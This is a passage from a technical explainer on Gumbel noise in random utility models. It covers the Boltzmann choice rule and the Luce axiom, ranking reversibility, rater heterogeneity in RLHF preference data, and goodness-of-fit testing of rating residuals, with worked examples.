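B's probability is the same in both columns because of these particular weights. In their proof, de Palma and Kilani derive an expression that also gives the gap between the columns, which for an option x with rivals y and z is proportional to w(y) × w(z) − w(x)². For B, this is 1 × 4 − 2² = 0. Gumbel-Min favours an option whose squared weight exceeds the product of its rivals' weights, as C's does.

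With three options, this expression never gives a gap of more than about 0.045. It comes closest when one option has about four times the weight of each of the others, or about a quarter of it. But the gap grows quickly as the number of options rises. Suppose there is one favourite with weight 4 and every rival has weight 1:

| Number of options | Favourite wins under Gumbel-Max | Favourite wins under Gumbel-Min |
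|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.571 | 0.656 |
| 10 | 0.308 | 0.515 |

Under Gumbel-Max noise, each extra rival adds another chance that a large upward error will beat the favourite. With ten options, the favourite wins less than a third of the time under this noise, but more than half the time if the noise is reversed.

Even with three options, Gumbel-Max and Gumbel-Min can give choice probabilities that are close in absolute terms but far apart in relative terms. If two options have weight 1 and a third has weight 0.01, people choose the third 0.5% of the time under Gumbel-Max and 0.02% under Gumbel-Min. An analyst who assumed the wrong one would misestimate the rate of these rare mistakes by a factor of about 26.

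### Ranking from the top and from the bottom

The direction of the noise also causes a problem for rankings. Suppose someone ranks three tones, sometimes from loudest to softest and sometimes from softest to loudest. We would expect the order "first tone loudest, second in the middle, third softest" to be equally common either way. This property is called reversibility.

Luce found in 1959 that his axiom conflicts with reversibility. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, extended his result into an impossibility theorem, which Yellott sets out for three options. The theorem combines reversibility with two other assumptions. The first is that the chance of choosing an option equals the chance of ranking it ahead of its rivals. The second is that people rank by repeated choice, picking first from all three options and then independently from the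 remaining two. If all three assumptions hold under both instructions, every option must be equally likely to be chosen.

The first step of the proof is to show that both kinds of ranking follow the Boltzmann rule. Agreement and repeated choice together imply Luce's axiom, so there are weights v(A), v(B) and v(C) for picking the best and a second set for picking the worst. By reversibility for pairs, the odds of calling A better than B equal the odds of calling B worse than A, so the weights for "worst" are 1/v(A), 1/v(B) and 1/v(C), apart from a common factor that cancels.

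The second step compares the rankings of all three. Call the options i, j and k, with i the best and k the worst. Someone who starts from the top produces this order with probability

v(i)/(v(i) + v(j) + v(k)) × v(j)/(v(j) + v(k))

Someone who starts from the bottom first picks k as the worst, then picks j as worse than i. The probability is the same expression with i and k swapped and every weight replaced by its reciprocal:

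(1/v(k))/(1/v(i) + 1/v(j) + 1/v(k)) × (1/v(j))/(1/v(j) + 1/v(i))

Setting the two equal and simplifying leaves

v(j)² = v(i) × v(k)

The square of the middle option's weight, v(j)², must therefore equal the product of the other two weights. This has to hold for every ranking, so it holds with each option in the middle. Multiplying both sides by v(j) shows that v(j)³ equals the product of all three weights for every option j. The three weights are therefore equal, and each option has a probability of 1/3.

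In the example with weights 1, 2 and 4, the two instructions give these probabilities:

| Order, best to worst | Ranking from the best down | Ranking from the worst up |
|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| B, C, A | 0.229 | 0.190 |
| C, A, B | 0.190 | 0.229 |
| A, C, B | 0.095 | 0.057 |
| B, A, C | 0.057 | 0.095 |
| A, B, C | 0.048 | 0.048 |

The two orders with B in the middle match because 2² = 1 × 4. The other four differ by 0.038. Yellott searched possible weights by computer and found no mismatch above 0.05 for three options. He considered a difference that small practically impossible to detect in an experiment.

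His judgment may be too pessimistic now that researchers can recruit large numbers of people online. If the utilities are already known, about 1,300 independent choices would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a choice probability of 0.571 from one of 0.610 at the usual 5% significance level. Longer lists make the difference easier to detect, as the figures for ten options suggest, and some choice experiments exploit this asymmetry.

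The noise explains the theorem. Rankings from the top follow the Boltzmann rule only if the noise is Gumbel-Max, and rankings from the bottom follow it only if the noise is Gumbel-Min. The two rankings can agree in general only if these distributions give the same choices among three options, and by the uniqueness theorem they don't. Yellott says the mismatch is small because the Gumbel curve is only moderately lopsided.

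Symmetric noise avoids the problem. With normal noise, for example, sorting the totals from the top or from the bottom gives the same probabilities for any number of options. Yellott proves that only symmetric noise does this for every number of options. He also found asymmetric noise that gives the same probabilities with three options but not with four, but it comes from the family of oscillating densities described earlier and is not a serious candidate for human judgment.

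We could also drop the assumption that people rank a list by repeated choice. They may look for the best and worst items first and then fill in the middle, which the Boltzmann rule for repeated choices doesn't allow for. Skvoretz, Windell and Fararo (1974), in *Luce's Axiom and Occupational Prestige*, tested both this assumption and the choice axiom by asking people to compare or rank occupations by prestige.

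### Does the question change the noise?

A model can keep the Boltzmann rule for both "pick the highest" and "pick the lowest" if the noise changes direction with the question. Yellott suggested this in 1977 as a way around Luce's result. Someone who looks for the worst option reverses the utilities but not the noise, then picks the highest value of

−u(i) + e(i)

where e(i) is still Gumbel-Max. On the original scale, this is the same as picking the lowest value of u(i) − e(i), whose noise is Gumbel-Min. The algorithm of Martín-Urcelay and colleagues switches its noise in this way.

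So in their word task, the long tail always points towards whatever the person is looking for, whether that is the most positive word or the least positive one. The noise then depends on the instruction as well as on the word and the person.

This has a reasonable psychological explanation. A person looking for a positive word may search for pleasant associations, and occasionally a strong one comes to mind. Asked for a negative word, the same person searches for unpleasant associations. If the noise comes from this search, its direction should change with the question. De Palma and Kilani acknowledge a referee's point that asking for the best, the worst or both may lead to different choice probabilities in practice, although their own theory assumes one underlying ranking. But the explanation's plausibility isn't evidence that the noise behaves this way, and Yellott offered his suggestion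 only to make the equations consistent.

This explanation is less plausible for simple perception. Random variation in the ear probably depends little on whether someone is listening for the loudest or the softest tone. If the noise arises there, it should have the same direction for both questions, so at most one of them can produce exact Boltzmann choices.

The other argument for switching is that it gives a simple formula for both questions, and with three options the error is small even if the noise doesn't really change. Surveys that ask people to mark the best and worst items on a list rely on a similar shortcut. According to de Palma and Kilani, most software for these surveys uses a model called MaxDiff, which multiplies a Boltzmann probability for the best item by a Boltzmann probability, with the signs of the utilities reversed, for the worst of the remaining items. This causes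 no problem with three items, because the worst of the remaining two is the loser of a pair. With four or more, the model in effect uses Gumbel-Max noise for the best item and Gumbel-Min noise for the worst.

Some applied researchers regard this kind of inconsistency as a drawback. *Estimation of Stated Preferences from Incomplete Rankings* develops a model based on Luce's axiom for surveys in which analysts know only the ranks of some of the best and worst options. The paper lists the lack of reversibility among the model's less desirable features and warns that it may limit where the model applies, even though the model is easy to compute. De Palma and Kilani go further and question whether Boltzmann formulas for both best and worst choices are plausible.

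They propose keeping one kind of noise for both questions. If it is Gumbel-Max, the best choices follow the Boltzmann rule and the worst choices follow a formula with alternating signs. For A, the formula gives

P(A is lowest) = 1 − 1/3 − 1/5 + 1/7 = 0.610

whereas the model that switches noise gives 0.571. The extra computation is trivial for a short list, though the number of terms doubles with each added option. The authors leave it to future work to compare such models with MaxDiff on real surveys.

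Switching also leaves the noise undefined when the question doesn't ask for the highest or lowest item. For example, when someone rates a word's positivity from 1 to 10, the model doesn't predict which way the residuals should be skewed.

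## Why expect Gumbel noise in people, and when do its conditions fail?

People would have Gumbel noise if their impression of an option came from the strongest of many small signals, and close to normal noise if it came from the sum of many small influences. Neither account is obviously right, and Matějka and McKay write in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that there is no clear economic or psychological justification for extreme-value noise. Many researchers use it because it makes the mathematics easy. Several other arguments lead to the Boltzmann rule without assuming Gumbel noise.

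### The strongest signal or the sum of signals

Suppose someone judges how positive the word "holiday" is by recalling memories and basing the score on the most pleasant one. With many independent memories, the score approximately follows a Gumbel-Max distribution, provided that very pleasant memories are neither impossible nor too common.

The calculation is simplest when the signals are exponential. If each one exceeds x with probability exp(−x/s), the strongest of n signals is at most x with probability

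(1 − exp(−x/s))^n ≈ exp(−n × exp(−x/s))

which is the CDF of a Gumbel-Max distribution with its peak at s × ln n. An option's weight is then n, the number of signals it sets off. If A, B and C set off 10, 20 and 40 signals, C wins 4/7 of the time.

We can get this result without a limit theorem. There are 70 signals, each is equally likely to be the strongest, and 40 of them belong to C. This reasoning works for any continuous distribution of signals, so the Boltzmann rule can hold exactly even if the scores aren't Gumbel. This is consistent with Yellott's uniqueness theorem, which requires the noise to have the same shape for every option. With normal signals, for example, when an option sets off more signals, its noise changes in shape as well as location.

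The Gumbel shape itself fails more easily. If pleasant feeling has a ceiling, the strongest memory often lies just below it, and the distribution's long tail can be on the left instead of the right. If the chance that a signal exceeds x falls only as fast as 1/x², the maximum has a much longer right tail than a Gumbel distribution. If one mood affects every memory, the signals aren't independent.

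The rival argument is that, by the central limit theorem, the sum of many small independent influences is close to normal as long as none of them dominates. This fits the linear score model better, because that model already treats a score as a sum of weighted features, and whatever the features leave out would presumably add up too. The two mechanisms can also mix. Someone might take the strongest association for each of four aspects of a photograph and add the results. The sum of four independent Gumbel terms of equal scale has a skewness of 0.57, half that of a single term.

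Which argument applies probably depends on the task. A person listening for the loudest sound may well respond to the strongest signal. Someone who compares two chatbot answers for accuracy, tone and length seems more likely to add up their judgments on all three.

### The best of many unseen variants

Economists have another reason to expect maxima. A person who chooses a district to live in really chooses a particular house, but the analyst records only the district. Leonardi (1982), in *The Structures of Random Utility Models*, models this as a search. At each step, the searcher views a house, which is in district i with probability q(i). The house's value is the district's utility u(i) plus a random term. The searcher keeps the best house so far, and after many viewings it is in district i with probability

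P(i) = q(i) × exp(β × u(i)) / (sum of q(j) × exp(β × u(j)) over all districts j)

If every district is equally likely to come up, this is the Boltzmann rule with β in place of 1/s. Otherwise, districts with more houses on the market have an advantage.

The random term for each house has a hazard rate, which is the density at x divided by the chance of exceeding x. The formula holds if this rate approaches a positive, finite value β as x grows. Exponential, logistic and Gumbel-Max noise all meet this condition, so the random term needn't be Gumbel. Leonardi concludes that because so many distributions lead to the same choices, we can learn little about the underlying noise from a good fit to the Boltzmann rule.

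Normal noise doesn't meet the condition, because its hazard rate grows without limit. In theory, the searcher always ends up in the best district eventually, but Leonardi points out that this happens too slowly to matter in practice. If two districts are equally likely to come up and their utilities differ by half a standard deviation of the noise, the odds in favour of the better one are just under 4 to 1 after a hundred viewings and about 12 to 1 after a million. The Boltzmann rule is still a good approximation, but its noise scale depends on how long the person searched.

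This argument suits choices of houses and jobs, although Leonardi considers it unrealistic that the chances q(i) stay fixed, since people learn where to look. The argument suits ratings of words or chatbot answers much less well, because the rater sees the whole item and has no hidden variants to search through.

### Convenience

Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, say they use the Gumbel distribution because such distributions "approximate Gaussian noise while possessing useful analytic properties". In their experiments, participants moved a slider to make, for example, a musical chord as pleasant as possible. The model treats each point on the slider as an option with its own utility and Gumbel noise, which gives a Boltzmann formula for where the slider stops. With Gaussian noise, the probability would be an integral with no closed form.

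Gumbel noise approximates normal noise better in pairwise choice probabilities than in the noise distribution itself. If a Gumbel and a normal distribution have the same mean and standard deviation, their CDFs differ by up to 7 percentage points. The probabilities of choosing between two options differ by at most 2.3 points, and by less than 1 if we adjust the noise scale for the best fit. An analyst who only predicts pairwise choices can assume Gumbel noise for convenience and lose little accuracy, but that convenience is no reason to expect Gumbel residuals in ratings.

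A slider has many more than two points, and the drinks example in the previous section showed that normal and Gumbel noise can give different predictions when many options have independent noise. Harrison and colleagues argue that their method would still explore the options sensibly with normal noise. They also doubt that the noise is independent, since neighbouring points on a slider look or sound almost the same. People's earlier trials might also influence their later ones. The researchers checked this in an experiment on emotional speech by giving some sequences of trials to one person and passing others from person to person. The results were much the same.

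### Routes that need no Gumbel noise

Luce's choice axiom leads to the Boltzmann rule directly. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, state it as follows. For any option a in a smaller set S that is part of a larger set T,

P(a from T) = P(a from S) × P(the choice from T lies in S)

If options A, B and C have weights 1, 2 and 4, a person choosing from all three picks B or C with probability 6/7, and a person choosing between B and C picks C with probability 2/3. The product is 4/7, which is the probability of picking C from all three. To derive the rule, we pick a reference option and define every other option's weight as its odds against the reference. Under the axiom, these odds are the same in every set, so the choice probabilities must be proportional to the weights.

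This proof also assumes that every option has some chance of being chosen in every pair. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that without this assumption, the axiom describes someone who first narrows the set to the options they consider best and then chooses among those by the Boltzmann rule. Luce called his axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality", but whether people obey it is an empirical question.

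Maximum entropy is another route, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list it among the usual justifications for the Boltzmann rule. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

−(sum of P(i) × ln P(i) over all options i)

and it is highest when the probabilities are equal. Suppose we know only the average utility that a person obtains from their choices. Among all the probabilities with that average, the ones with the highest entropy satisfy

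ln P(i) = u(i)/s + constant

which is the Boltzmann rule. In the example with weights 1, 2 and 4, the average utility is 0.99 and the entropy is 0.96. Someone who picked C with probability 5/7, A with probability 2/7 and never B would obtain the same average, but with an entropy of only 0.60.

This makes the Boltzmann rule a cautious guess for an analyst who knows little else. It doesn't explain why a person would choose that way, and the formula changes if the analyst knows more. For example, if the analyst also knew how much the person's utility varied from choice to choice, the formula would generally need an extra term in u(i)².

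### Costly information and limited time

Matějka and McKay derive the rule from the person's own problem. Their chooser doesn't know what each option is worth and can find out only at a cost. The cost is proportional to the reduction in the entropy of the person's beliefs, or roughly to the number of yes-or-no questions they would have to ask. The person decides what to ask, and how much, to maximize the average payoff minus the cost. The best strategy gives

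P(i) = p(i) × exp(v(i)/λ) / (sum of p(j) × exp(v(j)/λ) over all options j)

where v(i) is the payoff from option i, λ is the cost of a unit of information, and p(i) is how often the person picks option i on average across all the situations they considered possible. If the options look alike beforehand, every p(i) is the same and we get the Boltzmann rule, with λ as the noise scale.

Prior beliefs change the result. Suppose someone's beliefs lead them to pick A half the time overall, and B and C a quarter of the time each. When the payoffs give A, B and C weights of 1, 2 and 4, this person picks them 25%, 25% and 50% of the time. They pick A as often as B, although B is worth more. Adding an option can even make the person more likely to pick an existing one, by changing what they find worth investigating. Matějka and McKay note that no random utility model allows this.

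*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) raises an objection to treating the Boltzmann rule as a model of limited rationality: someone who followed the rule exactly would need a perfect estimate of what each option is worth. Rational inattention partly answers this. In that theory, the person asks questions about the options and chooses based on the answers. The answers depend on the true payoffs, so the choice probabilities do too, and the person never has to know the payoffs exactly. However, they do have to choose the best possible questions, which is also demanding for someone with limited attention.

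Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues describe a more mechanical process in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2021). The person holds one option in mind and compares it with another, accumulating noisy evidence until it is strong enough to favour one of them. The favoured option becomes the one in mind, and the process repeats until time runs out. Psychologists call the comparison stage a drift-diffusion model. Its noise is normally distributed, but the chance of favouring one option over another follows a logistic curve.

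For example, suppose B has weight 2 and C has weight 4. Each time the person compares them, C wins with probability 2/3. In the long run, switches from B to C must be as frequent as switches from C to B. If the person is equally likely to glance from B to C as from C to B, they have C in mind twice as often as B. The same holds for every pair, so the probability that an option is in mind when time runs out follows the Boltzmann rule. The match is only approximate, since the deadline may come before the process settles down. It also depends on the pattern of glances, so an eye-catching option can gain an advantage unrelated to its utility.

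Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues illustrate the effect of time with a choice between QR codes that each pay one euro per black square. Someone with no time picks whichever code stands out. Someone with a few seconds might check four of the 441 squares in each code and often choose wrong, while someone with unlimited time counts the squares and always picks the best. In their model, the noise scale shrinks as people get more time.

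A test of rating residuals can only test the argument from Gumbel noise. Luce's axiom restricts choices but not the scores people give to single items. The inattentive chooser makes mistakes because some questions weren't worth asking, and the searcher makes them because each comparison has normal noise. In all these cases, ratings could have normal residuals while choices followed the Boltzmann rule. We could still write the choices as utility plus Gumbel noise, because the formulas match, but the Gumbel terms would be a mathematical device and needn't appear in ratings.

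Ratings might also be a poor guide to choices because people sometimes choose one option over another but give the other a higher value on a numerical scale. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites this 1971 finding by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. If the utilities depend on how we ask, the noise may too.

### Copies of the same option

Suppose a commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour. Under Luce's axiom, the odds between the train and the red bus stay even, and the blue bus has the same weight as the red one. Each option therefore has probability 1/3, so the axiom predicts that adding the blue bus raises the share of trips the commuter makes by bus from half to two thirds. The economist Gérard Debreu criticized the axiom in 1960 for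 its treatment of duplicates.

The problem is that the two buses' noise is not independent. Whatever makes the red bus attractive on a particular morning makes the blue one attractive too. If the two buses have identical noise, the commuter still takes the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time.

Most similar options are somewhere between these extremes. McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, relaxes the independence assumption by applying the logit formula to groups of similar options. In the usual version, called nested logit, the weight of a group is

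(sum of w(i)^(1/μ) over all options i in the group)^μ

where μ is 1 if the noise is independent and approaches 0 as the noise becomes identical. With μ = 1/2, two buses of weight 1 have a combined weight of √2, and the commuter goes by bus 59% of the time.

The inattentive chooser doesn't have this problem with known duplicates. In an example from Matějka and McKay, each bus is equally likely to be fast, with a payoff of 1, or slow, with a payoff of 0. Suppose the train has a known payoff of 1/2. A commuter who knows that both buses run at the same speed ignores one and takes the train half the time. A commuter who knows that exactly one bus is fast never takes the train and puts all their effort into finding the fast one.

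When people compare only two chatbot answers at a time, copies can't split the vote against a third, but similarity still affects people's choices. Two answers that share most of their text also share most of their noise, and the shared noise cancels in the comparison. People should therefore choose between them more consistently than between two unrelated answers with the same gap in utility, and a single noise scale can't fit both cases.

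### Raters who want different things

Pooling people can break the Boltzmann rule even if each of them follows it perfectly. Suppose that half of the raters give A, B and C weights of 9, 1 and 9, and the other half give them weights of 1, 9 and 1. The first group prefers A to B 90% of the time and the second group 10% of the time, so overall the choice is even. B against C is also even, and so is A against C. An analyst who fitted the Boltzmann rule to these pairs would expect each option to get 1/3 when all three are on offer. The actual probabilities are quite different:

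| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the raters | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Second half of the raters | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| All raters | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

A and C split the first group's votes, while B gets almost all of the second group's. This is the problem of the two buses again. If we treat differences in taste as noise, as McFadden does, then A's noise and C's noise are correlated because the same people like both.

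Data from chatbot training often have this structure. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models each annotator as following Bradley-Terry with their own reward function, and the choice probability in the pooled data is the average over annotators. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify the mix of preferences in such a group. Identifying the mix requires rankings of at least three answers.

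Pooled pairs can also hide which option has the higher average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which the data look as if everyone were indifferent. In a simpler case, suppose a quarter of raters choose A over B 95% of the time and the rest choose A 35% of the time. Overall, each option wins half the time. But if every rater has a noise scale of 1, A's average utility is 0.27 higher than B's, because the minority who favour A have much stronger preferences than the majority who favour B.

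### Raters and options with unequal noise

People can also share the same utilities but differ in how carefully they judge, and then their pooled choices don't follow a logistic curve. Suppose half of the raters have a noise scale s of 1/4 and the other half have a scale of 4. If two answers differ in utility by 1, raters pick the better one 77% of the time. A logistic curve through that point predicts 92% for a difference of 2, but the true figure is 81%, because the careless half still make many mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common remedy, giving each annotator a separate rationality parameter β, equivalent to 1/s.

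Noise can also differ between options. Imagine a familiar restaurant whose value to a person never varies, and several unfamiliar ones that are each, independently, equally likely to seem better or worse than the familiar one. Offered the familiar restaurant and one of the others, the person picks each half the time. With two unfamiliar restaurants on offer, the person picks the familiar one only if both of the others seem worse, which happens 1/4 of the time, while the Boltzmann rule predicts 1/3. With nine, the probability falls to 1/512, while the rule predicts 1/10. This holds for noise of any shape, including Gumbel.

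### Bias is not noise

Noise varies from one judgment to the next, whereas a systematic bias pushes judgments in the same direction. The usual example of such a bias comes from a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second answer, which can't be more likely than the first, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

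No noise scale can account for this if we assume people value the correct answer more, because under the Boltzmann rule people always choose the better of two options more than half the time. If 80% of people pick the wrong answer, an analyst using the rule will wrongly infer that its utility is higher by 1.39 times the noise scale, and collecting more answers will make the analyst more certain of this.

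Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to Boltzmann models of human decisions mainly because people make systematic errors, such as framing effects, anchoring on an initial number and loss aversion. Correcting for these errors by learning people's biases along with their preferences requires some restriction on the biases, because otherwise the same behaviour could come from a person who consistently picks what they like least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming that people make good use of limited time and memory, so that the model predicts the shortcuts a sensible but busy person would take. This assumption has something in common with rational inattention, but it allows many kinds of error that the Boltzmann formula doesn't.

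Ghafouri and colleagues accept that random utility can be a reasonable description of a weak preference, such as when someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. They worry that the same 75% could come from the order of the answers on the screen, or from people who have no opinion but must click something. They also looked at how consistent annotators were in two datasets. Dropping the least consistent ones changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

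A smaller group of raters would flip some close votes by chance, but dropping the inconsistent raters shouldn't move the average ratings so far if their inconsistency were only zero-mean noise. Those raters may have been biased, or they may have held different opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues also think many comparisons are sound, particularly when one answer is clearly better.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the Boltzmann formula but change β for each judgment. A language model estimates the probability D that the person's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the researchers set

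β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. Someone who gets the Linda problem right keeps a high β, because D depends on the chosen answer and not just on the question. The resulting chatbot favoured unbiased answers more often than one with a fixed β. The preferences were artificial, however: by default, the researchers marked the biased answer as the preferred one in three out of four cases.

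Lowering β reduces the weight of a biased judgment but doesn't reverse its direction. With three biased judgments for every unbiased one, the fitted reward favours the unbiased answer only if the unbiased judgments have more than three times the β of the biased ones. The method therefore depends on how well the language model identifies biased judgments, since the Boltzmann formula can't identify them.

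## How are residuals tested against a Gumbel distribution?

If the linear score model holds, Gumbel-Max noise gives the residuals a long tail above zero, and Gumbel-Min noise gives them a long tail below zero. To test whether real residuals have either shape, we fit both distributions and measure how far the data depart from each. Calculating the departure is easier than deciding how large it must be to count as evidence against a distribution.

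### The procedure

1. Fit the linear score model by choosing the weights and constant that make the sum of the squared prediction errors as small as possible.
2. Compute the residuals.
3. Plot the residuals against the predictions. Their average should stay near zero and their spread should stay the same from low predictions to high ones.
4. Fit a Gumbel-Max and a Gumbel-Min curve. The simplest way is to match the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the residuals. For both curves, s = SD × √6/π, or 0.78 × SD. The peak m is the mean minus 0.577s for Gumbel-Max and the mean plus 0.577s for Gumbel-Min.
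5. Plot the CDF of the residuals, which is the share of them at or below each value, on the same axes as the two fitted CDFs.
6. Draw a Q-Q plot for each fit.
7. Compute test statistics such as KS and compare them with limits that allow for the fitting in step 4.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 with a normal and a logistic curve, because a good Gumbel fit means little if a rival fits equally well.

Step 3 matters because pooling residuals with different spreads can change their apparent shape. Suppose the noise is normal for every item, with an SD of 1 for half of the items and 2 for the other half. The pooled residuals have much heavier tails than a normal distribution, about as heavy as those of a logistic distribution. An analyst who skipped the plot could therefore wrongly reject normal noise.

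Real ratings support this worry. *Predicting Aesthetic Score Distribution through Cumulative Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2017) examines votes from 1 to 10 in AVA, the photo collection that Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also used, and finds that the skewness of a photograph's votes depends on its mean score. This is likely because the scale has ends. If a photograph averages 9, a voter who disagrees can go only one point higher but eight points lower. Most of the photographs average between 4 and 7, where the ends matter less. If the shape changes with the prediction, no single curve can describe all the residuals, and it is better to test the residuals separately for low, middle and high predictions.

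Step 1 can also hide the shape of the noise if the model has many weights. Suppose we fit 300 weights to the scores of 1,000 words. Each word's noise influences the weights, so each residual mixes the word's own noise with a little of the other words' noise. Gumbel-Max noise has a skewness of 1.14, but these residuals would have a skewness of only about 0.67. Computing residuals on new words doesn't help, because the errors in the weights add roughly normal noise to the predictions, so the skewness is again about 0.67.

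### Ten residuals by hand

Suppose steps 1 to 3 leave ten residuals: −1.2, −0.9, −0.7, −0.5, −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.6. Their mean is 0 and their SD is 0.894, so s = 0.697. The peak m is −0.40 for Gumbel-Max and +0.40 for Gumbel-Min. The following table shows the value of both CDFs at each residual.

| Residual | Share of residuals at or below it | Gumbel-Max CDF | Gumbel-Min CDF |
|---|---|---|---|
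| −1.2 | 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.096 |
| −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.130 | 0.143 |
| −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.186 |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.317 | 0.240 |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.473 | 0.344 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.570 | 0.430 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.656 | 0.527 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.789 | 0.735 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.891 | 0.934 |
| 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.945 | 0.996 |

The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between the data's CDF and the fitted one. The data's CDF is a staircase that jumps by 1/n at each residual, so we have to check the gap just before each jump as well as just after it. For the residual in position i, x(i), the two gaps are

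F(x(i)) − (i − 1)/n and i/n − F(x(i))

For Gumbel-Max, the gap between the data's CDF and the curve is largest just below 1.1. Eight of the ten residuals are smaller than that, so the data's CDF is 0.8 while the curve is at 0.891, and the KS statistic is 0.09. For Gumbel-Min, the gap is largest at 0.2, where the data's CDF is 0.7 and the curve is at 0.527, so the KS statistic is 0.17.

Gumbel-Max fits better, but neither KS statistic is unusually large for ten points, so we can't reject either Gumbel curve, even though they have opposite skews. In *Goodness of fit tests for the extreme value distribution*, PirouziFard and Holmquist (2008) simulated samples of 20 from a true Gumbel distribution and fitted a Gumbel curve to each. The KS statistic exceeded 0.17 in about 10% of them. This limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so for ten points it is about 0.24, and both of our statistics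 are below that.

We can't reject a normal or logistic distribution with the same mean and SD either. Their KS statistics are 0.11 and 0.13, respectively. The ten residuals have a skewness of 0.44, between the normal value of 0 and the Gumbel-Max value of 1.14.

A more direct way to compare the curves is by their likelihoods. A curve's likelihood is the probability density it assigns to the whole set of residuals. With the best-fitting m and s for each curve, the likelihood under Gumbel-Max is 4.2 times as high as under Gumbel-Min, but only 1.5 times as high as under a normal curve. The residuals are therefore weak evidence for Gumbel-Max over normal noise.

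### Reading a Q-Q plot

A Q-Q plot compares each residual with the value that the fitted curve predicts at the same rank. To find that value, we set the Gumbel-Max CDF equal to a probability q and solve for x:

x = m − s × ln(−ln q)

For Gumbel-Min, the formula is x = m + s × ln(−ln(1 − q)). *The Goodness-of-fit Test for Gumbel Distribution* (Zainal Abidin, Adam and Midi, 2012) uses the common choice q = (i − 0.5)/n for the i-th lowest of n residuals. Subtracting 0.5 keeps q below 1 for the highest residual, where the formula would otherwise give infinity.

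The highest of the ten residuals has q = 0.95. Gumbel-Max predicts −0.40 + 0.697 × 2.97 = 1.67, close to the observed 1.6. Gumbel-Min predicts 1.17. The full comparison is:

| Residual | Gumbel-Max prediction | Gumbel-Min prediction |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | −1.17 | −1.67 |
| −0.9 | −0.85 | −0.86 |
| −0.7 | −0.63 | −0.47 |
| −0.5 | −0.44 | −0.18 |
| −0.2 | −0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0 | −0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
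| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 1.1 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 1.6 | 1.67 | 1.17 |

We plot each residual on the vertical axis against its predicted value on the horizontal axis. If the curve fits, the points lie near the diagonal line where the two are equal. The Gumbel-Max points lie near this line. The Gumbel-Min points form a shallow U, above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, which shows that the curve is skewed in the wrong direction. If we tested left-skewed residuals against Gumbel-Max, the points would form an arch instead. Normal residuals also form an arch against Gumbel-Max, but a flatter one.

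When the residuals have heavy tails, the lowest points fall below the line and the highest rise above it, so the plot is steep at both ends. This can mean that the noise itself has heavy tails, or that step 3 failed and the residuals have unequal spreads.

Whole-number ratings produce flat steps, because many residuals share the same value while the values predicted for them keep rising. The steps are clearest when many people rate the same item. When predictions differ between items, the steps blur, but the plot in step 3 has diagonal stripes, one for each possible rating. Rounding also affects the tests. A comment in the source code of statsmodels, a Python statistics library, warns that the KS test is valid only for continuous distributions.

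PirouziFard and Holmquist mention that Q-Q plots are difficult to read because points at the ends scatter more than those in the middle. For Gumbel-Max, the extra scatter is mostly at the top. The highest of any number of draws varies as much as a single draw, with an SD of 1.28s, while the lowest of ten draws has an SD of only about 0.42s. In the example, the highest residual could easily have been 0.9 larger or smaller, so its closeness to the line is partly luck. A lowest residual 0.9 from the line would be a much stronger reason to doubt the fit.

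### A statistic that gives more weight to the tails

The KS statistic depends only on the largest gap between the two CDFs, which is usually near the middle. In the tails, both CDFs approach 0 or 1, so the gap must shrink even if the curve fits badly there. Stephens (1979), in *The Anderson-Darling Statistic*, recommends A², which corrects for this. It squares the gap at every point, divides it by F × (1 − F), where F is the fitted CDF, averages the result over the fitted distribution, and multiplies by the sample size n. A gap at the 1st percentile counts about 25 times as much as an equal gap at the median.

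For calculation, we sort the residuals and use

A² = −n − (1/n) × (sum of (2i − 1) × [ln F(x(i)) + ln(1 − F(x(n+1−i)))] over all i)

The sum pairs the lowest residual with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on. With the fits from the table, A² is 0.12 for Gumbel-Max, 0.61 for Gumbel-Min, 0.18 for the normal curve and 0.21 for the logistic curve. KS ranks the four fits in the same order. The Cramér-von Mises statistic, W², is similar but leaves out the division, so it weights gaps in the middle and the tails equally.

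### Why the standard tables are wrong after fitting

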